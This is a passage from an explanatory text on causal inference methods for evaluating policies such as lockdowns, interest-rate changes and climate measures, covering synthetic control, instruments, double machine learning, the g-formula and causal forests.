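| 1 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 130 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 74 | 120 | 65 | 97 |

None of the three regions moves in parallel with the first, but an equal mixture of B and C matches it exactly for three weeks. In week 4 the mixture is at 97, so the estimated effect is again −7. The key assumption is that a mixture that matched the first region in the past would have kept matching it without the policy. A match over many periods, including upturns and downturns, makes this more believable than a match over three weeks.

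To judge whether −7 is unusual, the analyst does placebo runs, repeating the whole calculation for each comparison region as though it had adopted the policy in week 4. If several of them show gaps as large as 7, the policy's apparent effect could easily be chance. With only three comparison regions, the region with the policy would show the largest gap by luck one time in four, so the test could never be convincing here. In a 2010 study of California's tobacco control program, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller had 38 comparison states. California had the largest gap of the 39 states, relative to how well the method had fitted each state's past. This would happen by chance about 2.6% of the time.

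The method fails if the place with the policy is too unusual. No average of other regions can match the region with the worst outbreak, since an average never exceeds its highest member. The method also requires a long record. *Effective climate policies for major emission reductions of ozone precursors* (2025) used a generalized version to check its estimates, but could not apply it to falls in emissions before 2005. In a new epidemic, the record may consist of a few weeks in which almost nobody was infected, and many different averages of other regions would match that.

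Placebo runs do not detect a second policy that began in the same week. The gap between a region and its comparison includes the effects of everything the region did differently, so the method estimates the combined effect of the region's measures unless the comparison regions had the other measures too.

### A forecast as the baseline

If every place adopted the policy at once, only the past is left for comparison. In an interrupted time series, the analyst trains a model on data from before the policy, forecasts the following weeks and subtracts:

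effect in week t = observed outcome − forecast without the policy

A forecasting model can soundly estimate a policy's effect by predicting what would have happened without the policy and comparing that with what did happen, provided nothing else changed. The policy is not among the inputs, and nobody has to interpret a coefficient or an importance score. The model can rely on inputs that have no causal effect, as long as it would have predicted the outcome correctly had the policy never happened. Forecast accuracy is therefore directly relevant here, although it is weak evidence that a SHAP ranking is causal.

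CausalImpact, a free program from Google, automates this. It fits a Bayesian time-series model and can use other series as inputs, such as infections in a country without the policy. It reports an estimate of the effect and a range for it. The policy must not be able to change the inputs. If they included actual mobility after a stay-at-home order, the "no-policy" forecast would already include the order's effect on mobility.

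Past values of the outcome need the same care. In the earlier example, a policy lowered the outcome by 1 each week, and 80% of each week's level carried over to the next. If an analyst forecasts each week from the actual previous week, the gap between the actual and forecast outcomes is −1 every week. If the forecast uses only data from before the policy, the gap is −1 in the first week, −1.8 in the second, and eventually −5, the full effect.

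The usual check is to pretend that the policy began earlier, when it could have had no effect, and see whether the gap between outcome and forecast stays near zero. This tests the model's forecasts under ordinary conditions, but governments often act just before conditions become unusual. In the example of a government that acts on expected severity, the policy's true effect was −1. A model with no information on severity forecasts the long-run average, 0. But the average outcome in weeks when the policy is at 1 is +0.6, because the government has correctly anticipated trouble. The interrupted time series therefore puts the policy's effect at +0.6, the same wrong estimate that the forecasting model gave with the policy as an input.

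This design also cannot separate the effects of policies that start together. A comparison group would at least remove the effect of changes that affected everyone, which is why Goodman-Bacon and Marcus prefer difference-in-differences to designs with no comparison group.

### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that shifts the policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome's other causes, and that affects the outcome only through the policy. If Z is the instrument, P the policy and Y the outcome, the estimated effect is

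Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, P)

In the same example, P = U + e and Y = 2U − P + noise, where U is expected severity. Suppose again that the electoral calendar accounts for 0.2 of the variance of e. Adding the calendar as an input made the bias worse, but using it as an instrument gives the correct estimate, even if the analyst doesn't observe U. The calendar has a covariance of 0.2 with the policy and −0.2 with the outcome, so the estimate is −0.2/0.2 = −1.

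Data can show whether an instrument shifts the policy, but not whether it is unrelated to U. A small relationship with U biases the estimate most when the instrument is weak. If the calendar had a covariance of 0.02 with U, the estimate would be −0.82. If the calendar also accounted for only 0.02 of the variance of e, the estimate would be zero.

For interest rates, economists use surprises in central bank announcements. They infer the rate that traders expect from the prices of interest-rate futures. If traders expect 4.25% and the bank announces 4.50%, the surprise is a quarter of a percentage point. If they already expected 4.50%, there is no surprise, even though the rate has gone up. Researchers measure the change in futures prices over a short window, often 30 minutes, so that little besides the announcement can have caused it. Prices before the announcement should already reflect the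 bank's response to public news, so the change during the window is the real counterpart of e.

This helps with the price puzzle, in which prices seem to rise after interest rates do. In 2015, Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi used such surprises as instruments for US interest rates. They estimated that consumer prices fell slightly, rather than rose, after an unexpected rate increase, though the fall was not statistically significant.

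Surprises fail as instruments if the announcement also reveals something about the economy. A central bank that unexpectedly raises rates may reveal that it expects strong demand, and strong demand raises prices. Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi addressed this in 2020 by looking at share prices in the same window. An unexpected tightening should lower share prices, while good news about the economy should raise them along with interest rates. Consumer prices fell after the first kind of surprise and rose after the second. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson, among others, have also found that economic data published before the announcement partly predict the surprises, so they are less random than they seem.

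A central bank may also change its rate, announce bond purchases and hint at future decisions in a single statement, and a surprise in one futures price does not separate their effects. The result also describes the effect of a surprise under the existing policy rule, so the Lucas critique still applies to predictions about a new rule.

### Searching for breaks in emissions

All these designs require the researcher to choose a policy first. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, instead searched for sudden falls in emissions and then checked which policies had been adopted or tightened at about the same time. Their database covered about 1,500 policy adoptions and tightenings from 1998 to 2022 in 41 countries, which produced 81% of the world's emissions in 2019.

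They began with difference-in-differences for carbon dioxide from buildings, electricity, industry and transport, and handled developed and developing economies separately. The model adjusted for economic output, population, weather and country-specific trends. To find falls at unknown dates, it included a large number of possible steps:

log emissions = controls + Σ γ_js × (1 in country j from year s onwards) + noise

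Each γ_js is a possible permanent change in one country's emissions, and a selection algorithm keeps only the changes that the data support. The search found 69 large falls, or breaks, averaging 19.4%. Of these, 24 were in buildings, 19 in transport, 16 in industry and 10 in electricity. In 63 cases, at least one policy was adopted or tightened within a two-year interval around the break. Stechemesser and colleagues counted these 63 as successful policy interventions, which together cut emissions by an estimated 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes.

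The matching is the weakest step, because policies are so common. With 1,500 policies across four sectors in 41 countries over 25 years, each sector of each country had one about every 2.7 years on average. If policies were spread evenly at random, about 84% of random dates would have one within two years before or after, and 67% within one year. The actual share for the breaks was 91%. Real policies come in clusters, which would make chance matches rarer than this, but a match in time is still modest evidence that the policy caused the break.

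The evidence is better for some breaks. The UK set a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013, and emissions from British electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. Earlier studies had also found that the minimum price had a considerable effect. But the UK had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewable energy and announced that it would close its coal plants.

Stechemesser and colleagues credited the break to the whole mix in such combinations. About 70% of the matched breaks had two or more policies. They compared the average break for each type of policy when it appeared alone and when it was part of a mix. Bans and phase-outs in buildings, for example, came with a fall in emissions of about 32% in a mix and 13% alone. Taxes were the exception, with falls about as large or larger when they appeared alone. They conclude that subsidies and regulation often need a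 complement, usually a price on carbon, but acknowledge that one policy may dominate a mix or even weaken it.

These averages cover only policies that coincided with a large break. For example, governments might try a mix 100 times and get 10 breaks of 30%, and try a tax alone 10 times and get 5 breaks of 15%. The average break would be twice as large for the mix, but the average reduction per attempt would be 3%, compared with 7.5% for the tax. The sizes are also probably too high, because a fall exaggerated by chance is more likely to pass the detection threshold. Stechemesser and colleagues got similar sizes from a generalized synthetic control, but they applied it to breaks they had already selected from the same data.

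When the paper came out, experts commented on what its search could miss. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called it the most sophisticated study to date, but noted that it misses the cumulative impact of thousands of smaller efforts. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London pointed out that most climate policies work slowly, for example by making new equipment more efficient. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics objected that the results overlook the UK's 2008 Climate Change Act, which created the country's system of carbon budgets. Stechemesser and colleagues say they cannot quantify policies with minor effects. The smallest fall in emissions their search could detect ranged from 4.5% to 13%, so a policy with no detected break may still have reduced emissions.

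*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) tested the search on simulated data from ten places over 30 periods. The established algorithm worked well when four places had one break each. It did much worse with twelve breaks in eight places, where the paper's own Bayesian method remained accurate. The 69 breaks in 164 country-sectors resemble the easier case, but only if the search did not miss many. The paper also shows that no method can reliably recover the exact year of a break of a given size, because the step variables for neighboring years are almost identical. Allowing for this requires a wider window, which makes chance matches more common.

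Konrad and colleagues then reanalyzed a study by Koch and colleagues, which had used the same approach and found ten falls in emissions from road transport in 15 European countries. The new method found many of the same breaks and several others, including one in Italy between 2007 and 2010. Konrad and colleagues matched the Italian break to biofuel quotas, incentives for cleaner cars and a congestion charge in Milan. The financial crisis happened in the same years, and although the model controls for economic output, it may not capture all of a recession's effects on driving. Konrad and colleagues call the assumption that policy caused the breaks "rather strong" and avoid firm causal claims.

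Another response is to assess each country's policies as a portfolio instead of crediting them individually. Arvanitopoulos et al. did this for 3,917 policies in 43 countries. They found that emissions per unit of economic output fell faster in countries whose portfolios specialized in particular sectors and types of policy, and that long-term targets strengthened the relationship. This gives some support to Ward's point about the Climate Change Act. But governments choose their portfolios and targets too, and a country that finds it easy to cut emissions may also be more willing to commit to cutting them.

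## Adjusting for measured causes with machine learning

Comparison designs are meant to work without a record of every confounder. Sometimes, though, researchers have a good record of what a government was reacting to, such as its staff's forecasts, and can adjust for it directly. This applies the back-door criterion, so the recorded variables still have to block every back-door path. Machine learning helps because the adjustment is largely prediction. Once the analyst has chosen one policy and its confounders, flexible models can learn how the confounders predict the policy and the outcome, without anyone having to guess the shape of those relationships or rank the models' inputs.

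### Double machine learning

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) sets out a popular method of this kind. It starts from two equations:

Y = θP + g(C) + noise

P = m(C) + V

Here C stands for the confounders, g and m are unknown functions, and V is the part of the policy that the confounders don't predict. The effect of the policy is θ. The analyst estimates it in three steps:

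1. Train a model to predict the policy from C, and subtract its predictions from the actual policy. Call the remainder P̃.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from C, without the policy as an input, and subtract its predictions from the actual outcome. Call the remainder Ỹ.
3. Fit a line that predicts Ỹ from P̃. Its slope is the estimate:

θ̂ = Σᵢ P̃ᵢ Ỹᵢ / Σᵢ P̃ᵢ²

In the 200 cities, density predicts an 80% chance of closed schools and an average R of 1.84 in dense cities, compared with 20% and 1.16 in sparse ones.

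| Cities | Number | Closure minus prediction | R minus prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, schools closed | 80 | +0.2 | −0.04 |
| Dense, schools open | 20 | −0.8 | +0.16 |
| Sparse, schools closed | 20 | +0.8 | −0.16 |
| Sparse, schools open | 80 | −0.2 | +0.04 |

The last column is always −0.2 times the one before it, so the estimate is −0.2, the true effect.

Predicting the policy as well as the outcome makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes. Flexible models often understate relationships because they trade some accuracy for stability. If both models learn only 90% of the difference between dense and sparse cities, the estimate is −0.193. If the analyst instead skipped the policy model and subtracted 90% of density's effect from R before comparing open and closed schools, the estimate would be −0.152. With two models, the bias depends on products of their errors, which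 are very small when both errors are small.

The other safeguard is cross-fitting. A flexible model can fit the noise in its training data, which distorts the remainders. The analyst therefore splits the data into several parts, or folds, trains the models on all but one fold, computes the remainders for the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested both safeguards by simulating how eligibility for a retirement savings plan affects household wealth. The true effect was about $6,889. A version of the method for yes-or-no treatments had an average bias of $47 with cross-fitting and $142 without it. When cross-fitting was kept but only the outcome model was used, the bias was $595. With only the treatment model, it was $756.

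Results on real data depend more on the analyst's choices. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much a hospital stay raised patients' out-of-pocket medical spending. For one group, five random divisions of the data into folds gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486, a small range compared with the standard error of about $940. But for the same group one survey wave later, double machine learning gave $937 and a method with simpler prediction models gave $2,534. They recommend repeating the analysis with different folds and different learning algorithms. They also stress that the method is useful only after the analyst has defined the effect and understood the assumptions that link it to the data.

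### Why time series need blocks

Cross-fitting works because a model can't have memorized the noise in rows outside its training data. But in a time series, a week in the middle of a lockdown is almost the same as the weeks on either side. If random folds put those neighbors in the training data, the model may still reproduce much of that week's noise. The usual remedy is to divide the series into blocks of consecutive weeks and hold out one block at a time. With data on many places, an analyst can instead keep each place's entire history in one fold, as *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2023) does.

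Some researchers also discard the blocks next to the one they hold out. Ciganovic, D'Amario and Tancioni (2026), in *Double Machine Learning for Time Series*, keep those blocks and train on whichever side of the held-out block is longer, even if that means using later data to predict earlier data. They compared the two designs in simulated economies with 100 variables. The table gives their results for five blocks. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

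| Time points | Bias, neighbors kept | Coverage | Bias, neighbors discarded | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.3% | 88.1% | 8.3% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 90.2% | 5.8% | 88.1% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 3.4% | 91.7% |

Discarding neighboring observations leaves too little data when the series is short, though it did better when unrecorded shocks lasted a long time. Both designs gave intervals that were too narrow at 50 time points, which is more than twelve years of quarterly data.

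Ciganovic and colleagues also found that the most accurate prediction models did not give the least biased effect estimates. They reduced the bias by about 24% on average in short series by choosing settings at which the prediction error was both low and stable.

Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026) argue in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* that special folds are unnecessary. They prove that random folds remove the same bias in large samples if observations far enough apart are independent. In their simulated time series, random folds did about as well as blocks with gaps, but each observation depended directly on only the previous four. Data on policies and epidemics often depend on values from further back, so blocks still seem the safer choice there. Balkus and colleagues also warn that standard errors must allow for correlation over time whichever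 folds the analyst uses, and that predicting the past from the future may not make sense for some questions.

### When little of the policy is left to explain

Double machine learning learns about a policy only from V, the part that the confounders don't predict. Take the government that acts on expected severity, with P = U + e and Y = 2U − P + noise, and suppose the analyst now has an exact record of U. V is then e, and the method correctly estimates −1. With n independent weeks and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error is about

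σ / √(n Var(e))

so the estimate becomes less precise the more closely the government follows U. Errors in the prediction models also do more damage. The table assumes 100 weeks and σ = 1. In the last column, each model captures only 90% of how the policy or the outcome depends on U.

| Variance of e | Standard error with perfect models | Average estimate with 90% models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
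| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.0025 | 2.0 | +0.60 |

In the last row, a beneficial policy looks harmful even though the analyst has recorded the only confounder. If e were always zero, as in the thermostat example, perfect models would give 0/0, which is undefined. The imperfect models would give an estimate of +1, produced entirely by their errors.

A model that predicts the policy almost perfectly therefore leaves little variation from which to estimate the policy's effect. Analysts should report how much of the policy's variation remains after the first step. For a yes-or-no policy, predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1 indicate the same problem. It also helps to leave out variables that affect the policy but have no other connection with the outcome, such as the electoral calendar, because adjusting for them removes variation that the method needs.

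### The advertising estimate

Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to their renewal simulation, in which advertising had no effect but ranked among the top three inputs by SHAP importance. They treated the other seven inputs as confounders, and the estimated effect of advertising had a p-value of 0.85. If advertising did nothing, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. The estimate is therefore no evidence of an effect, though it doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

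The same method estimated that discounts have a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. It failed because the data lacked a confounder, customers' need for the product. Dillon and colleagues say that any method that relies on adjustment will fail if a confounder is missing. In that situation, they recommend experiments or designs that use partial randomization, such as instrumental variables.

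Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to include a variable when analysts can't tell whether it is a confounder or a consequence of the policy. That advice is doubtful for policies, because in the earlier example of a stay-at-home order, including mobility turned a 0.7 reduction in R into an apparent increase of 0.2.

### Case counts between two lockdown decisions

Like the lagged outcomes discussed earlier, case counts can be both a confounder and a consequence of policy. In the following example, 800 regions each decide twice whether to lock down. At the first decision, a randomly chosen half lock down, which reduces their chance of high case counts from 75% to 25%. At the second, 80% of regions with high case counts lock down, compared with 20% of the others. The outcome is the later number of infections per 100,000 people.

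| First lockdown | Cases afterwards | Regions with second lockdown | Their infections | Regions without it | Their infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | High | 240 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| No | Low | 20 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Yes | High | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Yes | Low | 60 | 10 | 240 | 20 |

Regions that locked down twice average 27.1 infections, and those that never did average 32.9. An analyst who ignores case counts would therefore estimate the effect of two lockdowns as −5.7. The second lockdown would seem to raise infections by 4.8, because the regions that used it mostly had high case counts.

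Holding case counts fixed removes that confounding and gives the correct effect of −10 for the second lockdown. But it gives an effect of zero for the first lockdown, because that lockdown works entirely by lowering cases. A forecasting model with all three inputs would learn the same effects, and SHAP would assign the first lockdown zero importance. As in the mobility example, unrecorded public caution could also make the first lockdown appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

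The g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986, avoids both errors:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ_l E[Y | a₀, l, a₁] P(l | a₀)

Y(a₀, a₁) is the outcome under first decision a₀ and second decision a₁, and l is the level of cases between the two decisions. The g-formula weights each level of cases by how common it is after a₀, rather than across all regions as ordinary back-door adjustment would, so it preserves the effect of a₀ on cases.

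Two lockdowns: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5

No lockdowns: 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 42.5

The effect of two lockdowns is therefore −25, more than four times the estimate made without case counts. When there are many decisions, analysts train models of the outcome and of each intermediate variable, then simulate what would happen under a chosen sequence of policies. They can use machine learning for these models, but the models' errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

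Marginal structural models reach the same answer by weighting. Each region gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the decisions it made, given its history up to each decision. The first decision was random, so only the second matters here. A region with high cases gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if it locked down and 1/0.2 = 5 if it did not. For low cases, these weights are reversed. In the weighted data, case counts no longer predict the second decision, and the analyst can leave them out of the model for the outcome:

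E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = 42.5 − 15a₀ − 10a₁

The word "marginal" means that the model averages over case counts instead of holding them fixed.

Both methods assume that the recorded history includes every confounder of each decision. They also need overlap at every step. If only 1% of regions with high cases stayed open, each of those regions would get a weight of 100, and a few unusual places could determine the result.

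### Five measures in 113 countries

Barros, Manes and colleagues (2022), in *A causal inference approach for estimating effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, kept prediction and causal estimation separate. They used data from 113 countries up to 1 June 2020. They first trained boosted trees to predict R and mobility, and used SHAP to rank the inputs by how much the models relied on them. The best predictor of R was its own value a week earlier. They did not use the SHAP ranking to judge the policies.

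To estimate the causal effects, they compared days when countries introduced a measure with days that were not close to the introduction of any of the five measures. They weighted the comparison days to match the introduction days on cases, deaths, type of country and other measures in force. The table shows the estimated effect on time spent at home after two weeks and on R after three weeks, with 95% confidence intervals for R.

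| Measure | Time at home | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School closure | +13.3% | −19% (−37% to −2%) |
| Masks | No significant effect | −19% (−27% to −12%) |
| Working from home | +9.2% | −16% (−25% to −7%) |
| Closing cultural venues | +11.4% | No significant effect |
| Confinement | +9.1% | No significant effect |

The intervals for R overlap, and Barros and colleagues describe the effects as comparable, so the study does not support ranking the measures. They also wanted to estimate the effect each measure would have had if every country had adopted it, but they could not make the countries with and without the measures similar enough, so they estimated the effects only for the countries that had used them. This is a sensible response to poor overlap between the groups, and a SHAP ranking would not have shown that it was necessary.

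The study is still weaker than its framework suggests. No new measures were introduced close to the comparison days, whereas a country that closed its schools often introduced other measures soon afterwards. The weights account for measures already in force but not for those that followed, so the estimates may include some of the later measures' effects. The g-formula or a marginal structural model could have treated the later measures as separate decisions. A second analysis partly addresses this problem by comparing the introduction of each measure with that of the others. School closure again had the largest effect on R after two weeks in this analysis.

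Barros and colleagues also don't list the recent path of R among their matching variables. If governments acted when R was unusually high, R might have fallen anyway. Barros and colleagues treat a close match on the recorded variables as a sign that their estimates are robust to confounding, but they acknowledge that unobserved factors could still bias their estimates.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

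The data can't rule out a hidden confounder, but an analyst can calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a convenient way to do this for linear regression in 2020, based on the omitted-variable formula. Let a be the share of the policy's variation that the hidden confounder explains, after adjusting for the recorded confounders. Let b be the share of the outcome's variation that it explains, after adjusting for the recorded confounders and the policy. The size of the bias is

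SE × √(df × b × a / (1 − a))

where SE is the standard error of the estimate and df is the number of rows minus the number of coefficients.

Suppose a regression estimates that a policy lowers R by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.05 and df = 400. Let a and b be the shares of the remaining variation in the policy and in R that a hidden confounder explains. SE × √df is 1, so the bias reaches 0.20 and erases the estimate when ab/(1 − a) = 0.04. If a and b are equal, each must be about 18%. About 10% each would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

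Whether 18% is a lot depends on the subject, so analysts often compare it with the strength of a recorded confounder, such as recent case counts. But a hidden confounder need not explain equal shares of the variation in the policy and in R, and governments often respond strongly to what they expect. In the example of expected severity, U explained 80% of the variation in the policy (a = 0.8). A hidden confounder that explained that much would erase the estimate of −0.20 if it also explained just 1% of the remaining variation in R. A threshold of 18% can therefore offer little protection when policy closely follows unrecorded forecasts.

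### Explaining a causal forest

A government may also want to know where a policy works best. A causal forest estimates how an effect varies between people or places. It usually begins with the first two steps of double machine learning, which produce the remainders P̃ and Ỹ. It then grows many decision trees, which split the data into groups with different relationships between the remainders. To estimate the effect for one place, it gives most weight to the places that are often in the same group as that place.

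Some analysts apply SHAP to these estimates. SHAP then divides the difference between one place's estimated effect and the average effect among the inputs, instead of dividing a difference between forecasts. The result is more relevant to policy than an ordinary SHAP ranking, but it still describes the model.

Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, used a causal forest to estimate the effect of education on income from survey data on 15,360 Australians. An extra year of education raised income by an estimated $5,753 on average, with a standard error of $316. In the SHAP plots, the estimated benefit was larger for men, for middle-aged people and for people whose parents had high-status jobs. On a simpler importance score, which counts how often the trees split on each input, date of birth accounted for more than half of the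 total.

These patterns do not show what causes the benefit to vary. The forest adjusts for the causes of education, but not for the causes of the characteristics that go with a larger benefit. Rehill and Biddle point out that even if an experiment varied the school-leaving age, differences between occupations in the size of the benefit would still be correlational, because gender and parents' jobs affect which occupation people enter.

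The same applies to school closures. Suppose they lower R more in rich cities because more parents there can work from home. If the data include income but not remote work, SHAP will attribute the larger effect to income. A ministry could use this pattern to predict where closures will work well, if the pattern also holds in the cities it is considering. But raising incomes would not make closures more effective unless it also allowed more parents to work from home.

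Hidden confounding is another problem. Rehill and Biddle say that their data probably lack important confounders. If a missing confounder inflates the estimated benefit of education more for men than for women, SHAP will attribute the difference to gender. The bias can then look like a real difference in the effect, even if the true benefit is the same for both.

The maintainers of grf, a software package for causal forests, have also questioned whether SHAP is suitable for these models, because a causal forest uses its trees to weight observations instead of averaging the trees' predictions. Rehill and Biddle had to use different software for the SHAP plots, with 1,000 trees instead of 50,000. They still think the plots can help find mistakes. If a consequence of the policy was included among the inputs by mistake, it may appear near the top of the plot.
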